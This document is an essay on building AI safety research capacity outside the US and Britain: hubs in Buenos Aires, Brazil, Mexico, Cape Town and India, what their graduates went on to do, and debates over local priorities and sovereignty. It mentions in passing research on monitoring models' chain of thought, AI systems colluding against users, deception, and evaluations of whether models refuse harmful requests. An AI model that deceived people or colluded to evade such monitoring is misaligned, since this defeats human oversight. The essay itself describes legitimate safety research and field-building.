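Reshaping fits more easily with research on catastrophic risk. The author's technical example is MiJaBench, a Brazilian test of whether models refuse harmful requests in Portuguese and English. The theoretical example is gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI makes their participation unnecessary. Latin Americans have long discussed a similar process called dependency, in which a country loses the power to decide for itself because it relies on infrastructure that others own. A researcher who knows that history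 may have useful ideas about how such a loss happens and what slows it down. So far, nobody on the map has turned this similarity between the two theories into a research result.

The map's main finding is that the region has people and papers but no permanent laboratory. The author looked for a university group with faculty posts and computing resources that worked on oversight, dangerous capabilities or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and found none. The region's strong machine learning groups work on other subjects. Students and volunteers do the safety research, and the oldest of their organisations dates from 2022. The author concludes that the region lacks anchor institutions, which are permanent bodies, such as university groups, institutes or government offices, that keep researchers employed when a single grant ends.

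The author calls the map a first version and admits that it covers Brazil in more detail than Mexico and Central America. The map may also omit the beginnings of a laboratory. BAISH lists a sister project called FAIR, an AI safety research organisation at the University of Buenos Aires that works on alignment and existential risk. If FAIR gains permanent posts, the region will have the laboratory the author was looking for.

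### Buenos Aires

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) is probably the largest AI safety community in Latin America. Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo founded it in 2024, and its WhatsApp group now has over 250 members. It has run twelve introductory courses and a research workshop for more than 80 people in total. Its monthly events usually attract 50 to 80 people, about half of them newcomers.

Its most ambitious offshoot is AISAR, a six-month research scholarship. Good Ventures, which funded the programme, reports on its page *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) that Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé designed it for master's students and recent graduates. Established researchers at the University of Buenos Aires' Institute of Computer Science mentor the scholars. Six scholars took part in the second half of 2025, and the next round has places for 15. AISAR also announces seminars on a university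 mailing list, so it can reach computer scientists who have never heard of BAISH.

The hub's members have written about the same subjects as researchers in Berkeley. BAISH lists seven pieces of work from June to November 2025. One measures how well people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In another, models debated each other and were more persuasive when they argued for what they appeared to believe. A project that won first prize in a weekend competition identified four ways around a proposed moratorium on superintelligence and suggested ten amendments.

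The list also shows that this output depends on few people. It marks only three authors as members of BAISH, and the two founders account for six of the seven pieces. Three of the pieces were weekend projects, and most of the others had co-authors from outside the hub. Arcuschin, who helps to lead AISAR, co-wrote the study on monitoring, so the group is actually a little larger than three. Still, the research would probably suffer badly if one or two people took jobs abroad.

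BAISH has the same worry. Sixteen volunteers run it in their spare time, and the terms of its past grants do not let it pay salaries. It hired a part-time operations lead and some community managers using donations from its directors. BAISH now says it cannot grow without senior people working full time.

### Condor Camp and the Mexico City fellowship

Condor Camp, the project that Araújo worked on, brought Brazilian university students together for short residential courses. By 2024 it had held three camps in Brazil and was planning one in South Africa. It became a step between student clubs and research programmes. In *1 Year Update on ImpactRio*, a student group reported that 11 of its organisers and members had applied to Condor Camp and five had got in. FGV, a university where some participants studied, published a student's admiring account of Condor Camp, and two alumni started a class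 on interpretability in FGV's AI degree programme.

The South African camp ran in November 2024 with 24 participants and cost about $61,000. During the project a member of the organising team left, and Condor Camp, which has since wound down, handed more of the work to its South African partners. Surveys before and after the week suggest that participants learned a good deal about the field, including how hard it is to get funding. The number who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier fell from 15 to eight, while the number who saw funding as a barrier rose from five to ten.

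The AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City has closed too. *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* describes an eight-week programme at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México in January and February 2024, open to students and early-career researchers from any country. Each fellow would agree on a project with a mentor, and most would write a research report on a problem such as interpretability or the control of computing power. Mentors received $1,000 and could work remotely. Much of the appeal was being around AI researchers who were visiting Mexico City during those two months.

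Mexican organisers have since started again on a smaller scale. AI Safety México ran competition sites in Mérida and Guadalajara, and almost none of the participants had done safety research before. According to *Running Two AI Safety Hackathon Hubs in Mexico*, one of their projects won a place in a longer fellowship at Apart Research, which organised the competition.

### Cape Town

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems interact with one another and with people, including whether systems might collude against their users. AI Safety South Africa ran the programme, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, provided money and mentors. More than 1,000 people applied. At that stage the organisers had enough money for six fellows and hoped for 12 to 15. The Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative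 AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that they ended up with ten.

That acceptance rate is even lower than MATS's, but it partly reflects how attractive the offer was. *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (UCT AI Initiative, 2025), the University of Cape Town's advertisement, promised flights from anywhere in the world, accommodation and $3,000 a month. The research was similar to what a fellow might do in London. Two fellows built a tool to test whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a group discussion. Another designed a test of whether agents know when to share private information.

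The Cape Town fellowship was less African than its location suggests. Its ten fellows came from eight countries (South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland), so at most four came from Africa. None of the eight mentors the foundation names works at an African institution. The fellowship did show that people in Cape Town can organise a programme that researchers from richer countries want to join. Such a programme may be useful to researchers who cannot get an American or British visa.

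AI Safety South Africa is building local ties in other ways. It has run two introductory courses with over 100 participants each and organised a workshop at Stellenbosch University with the university's Policy Innovation Lab, which studies AI governance.

### Why programmes close, and what an anchor would change

The map's author attributes the closures in Brazil and Mexico to the thinness of the field, which describes the problem but does not fully explain it. A lack of initial funding cannot be the whole reason, since Condor Camp received two grants from Open Philanthropy totaling about $950,000, far more than BAISH has had. The Mexico City fellowship closed despite having a university host.

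A better explanation may be how much support remained between events. Condor Camp gathered students from across a large country for about a week, then sent them home to cities where each might be the only person interested in the subject. The Mexico City fellowship relied on visitors who left in the spring. BAISH's members live near one another and can meet every month. The scholars' mentors already have jobs at the university, so they could still supervise theses on AI safety if all foreign grants stopped.

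It is too early to say whether BAISH will last, though, because it is only about two years old and Condor Camp ran for at least that long before it wound down. Programmes with no regional focus also struggle to find funding, and some close. *Arkose is closing* announced the end of an organisation that had advised 311 professionals about moving into AI safety and could not find a funder. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* described a remote programme that was supporting 130 participants but had no funds for its current edition. The camp survived and was still raising money in early 2026.

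A local anchor institution would give people time to organise and continue safety research. The organiser of a 2026 hackathon site in Bogotá found that neither talent nor money was the main constraint. *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* reports that 179 people applied, 33 came on the first day, and the site cost $104 per participant. Apart Research ranked six of Bogotá's 11 projects in the top fifth of 216 worldwide, compared with three of seven from Buenos Aires and three of 14 from Cape Town. Bogotá therefore did at least as well as cities with established groups, although most of its participants had never done safety research and the organiser was a political scientist with six weeks to prepare. But the organiser also had a full-time job, and participants who wanted to keep working together afterwards had nobody to coordinate them.

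Good weekend projects do not require a laboratory, but some research does, because it takes a year of failed experiments and a volunteer with another job rarely has time for that. A permanent group could also keep its computing and data from one project to the next and train a second generation of supervisors. However, such a group needs a secure position, which the Future of Humanity Institute did not have at Oxford.

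Existing institutions could become anchors more quickly than new ones, but they have their own priorities. The University of Cape Town hosts the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, funded by Canadian and British public bodies. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* describes its purpose as building African leadership in AI governance and addressing risks that fall disproportionately on marginalised groups, such as fake images of women and girls. Jonathan Shock, a co-leader of the hub, is also affiliated with the Cooperative AI fellowship, so the hub might host research on loss of control, but that research would have to compete for attention with harms that people in South Africa already suffer. In Latin America, according to the map's author, institutions are also wary of safety programmes because American donors linked to effective altruism pay for nearly all of them.

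Singapore set up an AI safety institute early, so people who train there can apply to work at it, while a student in Bogotá who finishes a similar course has no such institute to apply to. STARA, a four-week technical course planned in Singapore for June 2025, was aimed at local engineers and postgraduates, including people already considering jobs at the institute. Its organisers hoped that an early success would win lasting support from government agencies.

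### Where the graduates go

Critics object that local programmes prepare people to leave. The map's author partly agrees, writing that the Latin American pipeline mostly leads people out of the region. Araújo himself now works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The few programmes that have followed their participants report the results below.

| Programme | People covered | What they did afterwards |
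|---|---|---|
| BAISH | Community of over 250 | At least 5 in full-time AI safety jobs, including directors; 20 in outside fellowships and courses |
| Condor Camp, Brazil | Alumni of the second and third camps (70% responded) | 4% in AI safety positions, 23% involved in research, 25% in community-building |
| Condor Camp, South Africa | 24 participants | 33% applied for entry-level positions, 8% reached later stages, 25% worked on local groups or similar projects |

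These figures suggest a problem other than emigration. Condor Camp's Brazilian alumni apparently tended to stay in Brazil and remain interested in AI safety, but had no paid work on it. Far more of them were building local communities than had a position in the field, even though the camp counted a temporary research fellowship as a position. In South Africa, the 8% represents two people. Participants there founded groups at two universities, and two others worked on evaluations for the British AI Security Institute through the Cape Town organisation, so they could do foreign work without emigrating.

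Condor Camp looked for students new to the subject, whereas MATS selects people who are nearly ready for a research post, so it would be unfair to judge the camps by MATS's job figures. At the latest Brazilian camp, 82% of participants thought they would probably not have achieved similar results without it. But they had just spent a free and enjoyable week there, and nobody followed similar students who did not attend.

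BAISH's results look more like the start of an outflow. The employers it names, such as Apart Research and 80,000 Hours, are foreign, though working for them may not always mean moving abroad. Its members also tend to go on to outside fellowships, a pattern seen beyond Argentina. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of 647 alumni of established programmes, found that 21.5% had done more than one programme.

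Some people have stayed and founded local groups. According to *Carreras con Impacto Outreach Results*, Fernando Avalos took part in a Latin American mentoring programme, where he worked on replicating an interpretability study, and then co-founded a Colombian AI safety group. He later wrote a paper with Sprejer and others on combining several AI judges to predict human preferences. He has since died, and the report on the Bogotá competition is dedicated to his memory.

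Whether emigration counts as failure depends on what a programme is for. BAISH wants to reduce the risk of human extinction and is happy to place people "locally or abroad". If an Argentine researcher in London helps to prevent a loss of control over AI, people in Argentina benefit as much as anyone. A donor with that aim can count every departure for a good job as a success, but a donor who wants Argentina to have its own experts needs some of them to come back or keep helping from a distance. At a weekend event in Bogotá, a Colombian engineer at OpenAI gave the closing talk by video, and three mentors, at least one of them at Google, advised teams online from Europe. That helped the teams, but a student spending a year on one problem needs a supervisor with time for weekly meetings.

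## The case for starting from local priorities

The volunteers in Buenos Aires and the fellows in Cape Town took most of their research questions from the existing field. People who hold the third position would first ask which AI risks matter most to the people of a region, then base its research on the answer. Loss of control might rank near the top of those risks, or it might not be among them.

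Supporters of starting from local priorities give three reasons, often in the same article. Some think "safety" should cover much more than catastrophe. Some think talk of extinction takes attention and money from people AI already harms. Others think a country has little say over systems it doesn't own. A reader can accept any one of these reasons and reject the other two.

### A wider meaning of safety

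*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for a broad definition. Its 25 authors are researchers and practitioners from Africa, including Jonathan Shock of the Cape Town hub. The paper describes AI safety as a field that deals with security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks. Catastrophic risk is therefore only a small part of its subject.

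They sort Africa's risks into the categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Malicious use includes police surveillance in Uganda and faked voices in Ghanaian mobile-money scams. Malfunctions include models that work badly because their training data came mostly from Europe and America. Systemic risks include lost jobs, data centres that use scarce water, and discarded electronics.

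Terms on this list can have different meanings in Berkeley. Safety researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Segun and colleagues use the phrase in the heading of a passage on autonomous drones, private military contractors, and the danger that armed groups in Nigeria or Mali might seize AI-enabled weapons. Those are serious risks, but someone who compared only the headings would overestimate how much the two agendas share.

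Segun and colleagues used the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries, to find out what African governments were doing. Seven of the researchers work at the centre that produces the index. One of its 19 areas is "safety, accuracy and reliability". A country counted as active in that area if there was evidence of a government framework, a government action or an initiative by anyone else, such as a charity. Eleven of the 41 African countries assessed (26.8%) were active. Only Kenya had evidence of all three, and Africa's average score was the lowest of any region.

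A country could meet this standard without employing anyone who studies catastrophic risk. Kenya's evidence, for example, includes a passage in a national digital plan that calls for a future AI strategy and more research on making AI reliable. But the data end in November 2023, so they miss South Africa's draft policy framework and the African Union's AI strategy, both from 2024.

The second edition of the index doesn't show whether the figure has risen. It covers 135 countries and has five broad dimensions, including Trust and Safety, according to African Wireless Communications (2026). Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that no legal framework covers 79.5% of the governance indicators in Africa, but those indicators concern AI governance in general.

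Segun and colleagues make five proposals:

- Governments should base AI rules on human rights, with most attention to the people whom AI is most likely to harm.
- An African AI safety institute should test locally developed models, study risks in the region and obtain enough computing power to evaluate leading foreign models.
- Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach people how AI works and how to recognise false content made with it.
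- A continental warning system should detect deepfakes and coordinated disinformation as they spread, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
- The African Union should hold an annual forum on AI safety, with a mandate of at least ten years, to report on incidents and negotiate jointly with technology companies.

The paper does not rank these proposals or estimate their costs. An institute able to evaluate leading models would be hard to build on a continent that, by the paper's figures, has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

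The African Union's list of risks is similarly broad. Okolo and Raji explain that its strategy lists environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values, which include misinformation and the loss of native knowledge. In the strategy, the African Union also asks governments to set rules on the safety of advanced AI systems, so a researcher could cite it to support work on dangerous capabilities.

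### Whether talk of extinction displaces present harms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are the best-known critics of work on existential risk. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies, including effective altruism, that they think inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence. Their paper links these ideas to eugenics. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces the paper on a page called *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

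Gebru's institute also studies the poorly paid workers the AI industry depends on, many of them in the Global South. In an interview with TIME, she said that people like to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and called this "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on". These critics think a safety programme in Nairobi is focused on the wrong subject if it ignores the city's data workers.

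*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar complaint, accusing wealthy people in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It accepts that existential risks deserve some attention, but questions whether they should come first and asks whose livelihood is at stake.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turned the critique into a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, drawing on journalism and blogs. They do not claim that any one critic holds every part of the argument.

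1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves. It helps AI companies steer public discussion towards the future. It leads politicians to concentrate on laws for future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

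For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's release explains both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives have dominated policy debates in other industries too, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. In California, the governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

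They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one kind of risk can increase attention to another. But they admit there may be trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, could reduce a present harm without reducing the risk of extinction.

Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he is not a neutral judge. The reply is still convincing about causes, since the critics offer little evidence that fear of extinction produced the investment boom. It is less convincing on whether present harms have lost attention or funding. Swoboda and colleagues note that public interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown and ethics organisations still receive money. But that interest might have grown faster without competition from existential risk, and their political examples are mostly American.

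The best experimental test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risk from AI, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI might do.

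The items on existential risk made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose slightly. In the second experiment, one result supported the critics, as people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

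So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but nobody in the experiments had to divide a budget. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accepts the result as evidence about individuals but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to "doomsday" talk, and asks why people shouldn't care about both the present and future risks of AI. An individual can easily care about both, but a department in Kampala with one vacancy has to choose which to hire for.

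Private donors who set out to reduce existential risk are probably the least likely to displace funding for local priorities. If Open Philanthropy had turned down Condor Camp, it would more likely have funded another project on catastrophic risk than a study of biased lending in Brazil. Researchers are harder to replace than money. In a country with very few AI researchers, a well-paid foreign fellowship on interpretability might go to the one person who would otherwise have studied hate speech in Oromo, though no one has measured how often this happens.

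### Owning the models

The argument from sovereignty is that a country can't shape systems it doesn't own. A foreign company that runs a model chooses the training data, decides which languages to support, sees how people use the model and can withdraw it. Segun and colleagues write that Africa "has every historical and policy reason to focus on sovereignty". They mention a 2020 report that China had spied on the African Union's headquarters through Huawei cameras, which the Chinese government denied, and worry about dependence on American cloud companies.

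LatamGPT, the regional model coordinated from Chile, is the leading Latin American attempt to act on this argument. A Chilean university hosts its computing, and President Gabriel Boric attended the launch. The project presents its purpose mainly as sovereignty and representation. The Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's safety work found no safety evaluations of the model, no tests for dangerous capabilities and no reports of attempts to break its safeguards.

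India's government uses similar language. In August 2026 it told parliament that it wanted "technological sovereignty across the AI value chain", according to the newspaper Financial Express. Soon afterwards it unveiled three models built in India. Socket AI, a Bengaluru company, developed EKA-1, a 26-billion-parameter model for mathematics, coding and reasoning that supports more than 100 human and programming languages. ZenteiQ developed two smaller models, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B.

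Financial Express did not mention any safety tests of the three models in its account of the launch, though the companies may have run some. The safety component of the national programme behind them has about 0.2% of the budget.

Testing before release would matter a good deal for EKA-1, which can carry out multi-step tasks, execute code and run on computers without an internet connection. Offline use suits a ministry or bank that handles confidential information, but it also prevents the developer from monitoring for misuse or fixing faults remotely.

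Even these projects rely partly on foreign hardware and backers. ZenteiQ trained its models on Google's chips, India imports its high-end graphics processors, and Amazon's cloud business is one of LatamGPT's main backers. Building a model gives a country more say over language and data, but little protection from a catastrophe that starts with another country's model.

A better safety argument for home-built models, which the governments do not seem to make, is that local researchers could study them before their safety training. Outsiders can rarely do this with leading models. Indian researchers, for example, could ask Socket AI for early versions of EKA-1 and study how its behaviour changed during training. EKA-1 is much less capable than the leading models, but Chen and colleagues found that methods developed on small models often worked on larger ones. A government that paid for a model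 could require the developer to give researchers this access.

### Safety work or development work

Sceptics object that much of this is ordinary development work or regulation labelled "AI safety". The objection is fair for some items on the African list. A water regulator needs no expertise in AI to deal with a data centre that takes too much of a town's water. Dealing with most electronic waste doesn't require that expertise either, and Ghana would receive this waste even without language models.

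An organiser of AI safety courses in Ibadan, Nigeria, answers doubts about the work there by distinguishing safety from other valuable work, such as using AI to improve harvests, diagnose disease or extend credit. In the organiser's view, safety work is about whether the laws, regulators and technical experts will be ready when advanced systems reach Africa's 1.4 billion people. The organiser also argues that weak institutions can themselves lead to catastrophe, because governments could gradually lose meaningful oversight of AI without any single dramatic failure.

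By that standard, the proposed safety institute clearly counts. The annual forum does too if it tracks incidents and bargains with companies, though it could easily become another conference. The warning system is safety work in the broad sense, and it might help with catastrophic risk if researchers used it to learn how automated persuasion campaigns behave. Public lessons about deepfakes are mostly education. The human rights proposal is a principle for lawmakers, and researchers would still have to decide what to study under it.

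The distinction is harder to apply to people than to proposals. The same organiser deploys AI in poorly equipped clinics and builds language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin. This is development work, but the organiser has learned from it that models trained on Western data often misinterpret how West Africans describe mental distress, a problem that someone who only tested models in a laboratory might never have noticed.

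The label matters most to funders. A foundation that wants to prevent human extinction has little reason to fund media literacy in schools, but a development agency might. One programme at the University of Cape Town aims to train more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries and to influence policy in at least two African countries. A public funder could sensibly support those aims, but a donor concerned with catastrophic risk would also need to know what the researchers will study.

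### Gradual disempowerment

The dispute over present and future harms is less sharp if a catastrophe can happen slowly, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. People could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power, because that influence depends partly on companies and governments needing them.

Segun and colleagues cite an industry estimate that Kenya has almost two million digital workers, many of whom depend on business from abroad. If AI lets a company in London handle its own customer service, the Kenyans who did that work lose their wages, and Kenya loses some bargaining power. The African mobile operator MTN already uses a chatbot for customer queries, and Segun and colleagues say this has affected how many call-centre staff it employs.

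The Brazilian mapmaker thinks fears about sovereignty and fears about superintelligence can be the same worry over different time periods. An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), connects the two differently. It argues that the political and social harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse, so reducing those harms would have some value even to a donor who cares only about extinction.

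However, dependency and disempowerment need different remedies. In a dependent country, power moves to people abroad, such as the owners of a foreign company, and a successful home-built model could bring some of it back. Under gradual disempowerment, people in the rich country eventually lose influence too. A Kenyan model that replaced Kenyan call-centre workers would make Kenya less dependent without giving its workers more power. The overlap between the two problems is therefore a good subject for research, particularly on how people keep political influence after their work loses its value, but it doesn't determine whether countries should build sovereign models.

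### How each view would treat election manipulation

Election manipulation is high on the African agenda, and Segun and colleagues give two cases. They say that AI-altered audio and social media bots worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, but their source is a BBC article whose title refers to misinformation about academic qualifications, so how much AI contributed is uncertain. The evidence for the second case, in Ghana, is firmer. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned ChatGPT accounts that a self-described youth organisation had used to write comments and articles about Ghana's presidential election.

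The table applies each view to cases of this kind.

| View | On the agenda? | What researchers would study |
|---|---|---|
| Keep research in the existing centres | Only as evidence of a dangerous capability | How persuasive new models are, probably in tests run in London or San Francisco |
| Local institutions, same catastrophic risks | Only if manipulation could reach a catastrophic scale | Whether AI agents could run a national campaign with little human help |
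| Wider meaning of safety | Yes, near the top | How to detect false content early in local languages |
| Displacement critique | Yes, before any work on extinction | Whom the campaigns harm and which companies profit |
| Sovereignty | Yes | Who has the power to detect and stop a campaign |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, if the effects last | Whether voters lose influence over several elections |

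OpenAI could ban the Ghanaian accounts because the group was using its service. That left a company in San Francisco to make a decision about a Ghanaian election, which supporters of sovereignty object to. But if the group had run a home-built model on its own computers, no company would have seen what it was writing. Ghana would then have needed people who could recognise the campaign from the posts alone, whatever languages they were in.

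## Whether talent is being missed: the evidence from India

The usual argument for looking for AI safety researchers beyond the United States and Britain is that talent elsewhere goes to waste. Someone is missed talent if they could do good AI safety research and would want to, but don't because of where they live. This definition excludes an Indian researcher who moves to Berkeley and works on loss of control, even if India loses by the move. It also excludes a gifted programmer in Pune who has heard the arguments about AI risk and would rather build payment software.

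India is a good test because it has many engineers but few people working on AI safety. Ankur Pandey, a software founder who organises AI safety events there, calls the Indian field "very small" for a country with so much of the world's technical talent. He wrote this to raise money for an online competition, but turnout at Indian events suggests he is right. The field's small size could mean that India has thousands of missed researchers, or that few Indians with the right skills are interested.

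### From a technical degree to a research post

A talent pipeline is the series of steps from first contact with a field to a paid research post, and the share of people who pass each step. In India it begins with a huge number of people with technical degrees, most of whom trained for jobs in software or engineering. Far fewer can do machine-learning research, which involves designing an experiment on a model, running it and judging whether the result is meaningful. Figures on AI skills or AI hiring are a poor guide to this smaller group because they can include people who add chatbots to bank websites.

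Records of who uses public computing are a closer measure of research activity, though they don't count researchers directly. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, rents out graphics chips at low prices. By November 2025 its users included 62 researchers and academic institutions, nine early-stage researchers and 22 students, according to a brief by the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. These users work on AI of every kind, and researchers with their own machines have no need to register.

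Under the scheme's rules, a researcher with at least 150 citations can have up to 5,000 chip-hours without a committee's approval, if chips are available. A high-end chip costs about ₹150 an hour, so the full 5,000 hours would cost ₹750,000, or roughly $8,600. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment trained a small model for about half an hour at a time, so 5,000 hours would cover about 10,000 attempts. Students and early-stage researchers need an approved institution to vouch for them. Someone who has finished a short safety course but has no university post may struggle to find one that will.

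Enrolment in a safety course is the step with the largest Indian numbers. Kumaraguru, Ravindran and Rajkumar (2024), in *Responsible & Safe AI Systems*, report that 11,880 people enrolled in their free online course between July and October 2024, and 5,114 registered for the exam. Numbers at community events are about a hundredth of the enrolment figure. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event* (2026), for people working on the subject in India, had 107 sign-ups. Pandey, Agarwal and Aditya, in *AI safety mixer (AI Impact Summit, India)*, record 81 people at a gathering in New Delhi during an international summit the same month.

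The ratio of 107 to 11,880 is not a pass rate. Both events had limited places, so attendance partly reflects how many people the organisers would admit. Some of the guests in New Delhi were probably foreigners visiting for the summit, and many who took the course may never have heard of either event. Still, if several thousand Indians were actively looking for a way into AI safety, there would probably be more than a few crowded events.

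The Emerging Technology Observatory counted 2,327 Indian articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024, but it defines safety broadly and counts articles instead of authors. The response to the IndiaAI Mission's December 2024 call for work on "safe and trusted" AI is another sign of the supply of talent. Universities, start-ups and charities sent in more than 400 proposals and the mission chose five, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*. An acceptance rate of about 1% could mean that dozens of good teams went without money, or that most of the proposals were poor. The committee's scores would help to show which explanation is right.

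Paid posts are the hardest step to count, for the same reasons that worldwide headcounts are unreliable. People also leave India at every step, and some come back. Of the three professors who teach the online course, Ponnurangam Kumaraguru earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and Balaraman Ravindran earned his at the University of Massachusetts, and both now work in India. Arun Rajkumar earned his in Bengaluru. Three careers are too few to estimate a rate of emigration, and even an accurate rate would not show how many people are lost to AI safety. Someone who leaves India for a doctorate in California might join Google DeepMind's safety team, or might end up improving online advertisements and may then be lost to the field. Data on where people move would need to be combined with data on what they work on.

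### The online course and the centre in Madras

The 12-week online course is a joint effort of IIIT Hyderabad, a technical university, and IIT Madras, one of the elite Indian Institutes of Technology. It runs on NPTEL, a national platform for free university courses. It has no selection process, and prior study of machine learning is helpful but not required.

The syllabus covers privacy, fairness, and the use of AI in courts, hospitals and schools. It also covers "rogue AGI", deception, and instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. Two weeks are on transparency, including attempts to understand a model's internal workings. Students who finish the syllabus will have encountered the main arguments about catastrophic risk but may not have run an experiment.

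Enrolment exaggerates how many of these students want to become safety researchers. The course carries three credit points, and at least one engineering college lets students count it towards a degree. SIT's *Scheme and Syllabus VII to VIII Sem AIML* (2026) lists it as an elective alongside ethical hacking and affective computing. Some students must have picked it because it fitted their timetable. The 43% who registered for the exam showed more commitment, since they had to pay ₹1,000 and sit it in person, but students who need the credits also have to take the exam.

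Open Philanthropy's *International Institute of Information Technology Hyderabad AI Systems Course* records a $7,000 grant for the course from the foundation's budget for reducing global catastrophic risks. The figures on students come from the organisers and cover enrolment and exams, but not what students did next. Following up with them would be easy, because NPTEL must have a way to contact everyone who registered for the exam.

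Ravindran also heads the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, the closest to an anchor institution among the Indian groups described here. CeRAI's *Safe AI* page lists work that includes a test of whether language models are fair and accurate enough for Indian law, and methods that keep a human involved while a system learns by trial and error. The centre also runs workshops and a summer school. Only some of this is relevant to catastrophic risk. DT Next's *IIT-M, Google launch AI capacity-building programme for govt officials* describes a CeRAI course that teaches civil servants to design, buy and use AI systems responsibly.

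CeRAI is a research centre with professors on the university's payroll, so it has no single intake or acceptance rate to compare with a fellowship's. It is clearly active. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), Ravindran discusses the complaint that India set aside frontier risks at the summit, where he co-chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI. The centre's website has separate sections for its researchers and its alumni, so anyone could trace many of the alumni and see whether they stayed in research and in India.

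### Impact Academy and AI Safety India

Impact Academy looked in India for a small number of people who might join the existing AI safety field. It was founded in February 2023, according to its *Brief Theory of Change and Plans*. It then supported Axiom Futures, an Indian offshoot that ran two programmes in the summer of 2024.

The larger was a careers course. *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* (2024) invited students and young professionals to 8–10 weeks of online seminars between June and August. The course was mainly for Indians, including those living abroad, and applicants could come from law or economics as well as computing. The organisers do not appear to have published how many people took part or what they did afterwards.

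Axiom Futures also ran a two-month, full-time pilot research fellowship in Bangalore. Fellows worked with mentors from established safety organisations and received a stipend, housing, office space and a week in London. This design addresses some of the objections to a purely local programme, because fellows could meet people who might later hire or recommend them. It would be most useful to know how many fellows got jobs through these contacts.

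By the end of 2024 Impact Academy was recruiting worldwide for its Global AI Safety Fellowship. Fellows would spend three to six months at a partner organisation, with a chance of staying on. Partners included the research centre that Stuart Russell founded in Berkeley and the British government's AI safety institute. According to Opportunities for Africans (2024), a scholarship listings website, selection took four to six weeks and placements would start in February or March 2025. Fellows needed a visa for the host country, but Impact Academy offered desks in other cities to anyone whose visa was late.

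So within a year Impact Academy had gone from training people in India to placing people from any country in the existing centres. That may have been sensible if it found that the best candidates were ready to work but had no employer. The change also makes it hard to use the fellowship as evidence about India, unless the organisation publishes how many Indians applied and how many it placed.

AI Safety India is a volunteer group with much less money. Its founder, Aditya Raj, had started an effective altruism group at the National Institute of Technology in Agartala, in the far north-east. *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, his appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, proposed a free ten-week online course for at least 100 people, in groups of five to ten. The course would be open to people in any country and end with a supervised two-week project. The best participants could go on to a residential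 fellowship in India and then write a paper.

The appeal raised nothing, but AI Safety India had invited applications for a first cohort due to start in June 2025, and Raj presents the group as active on his Effective Altruism Forum profile. The group has published no record of participants or placements. Pandey, by contrast, received a $10,000 grant for his competition to build software that makes AI safer. He hopes this theme will suit an Indian technology industry that prefers building things to writing papers.

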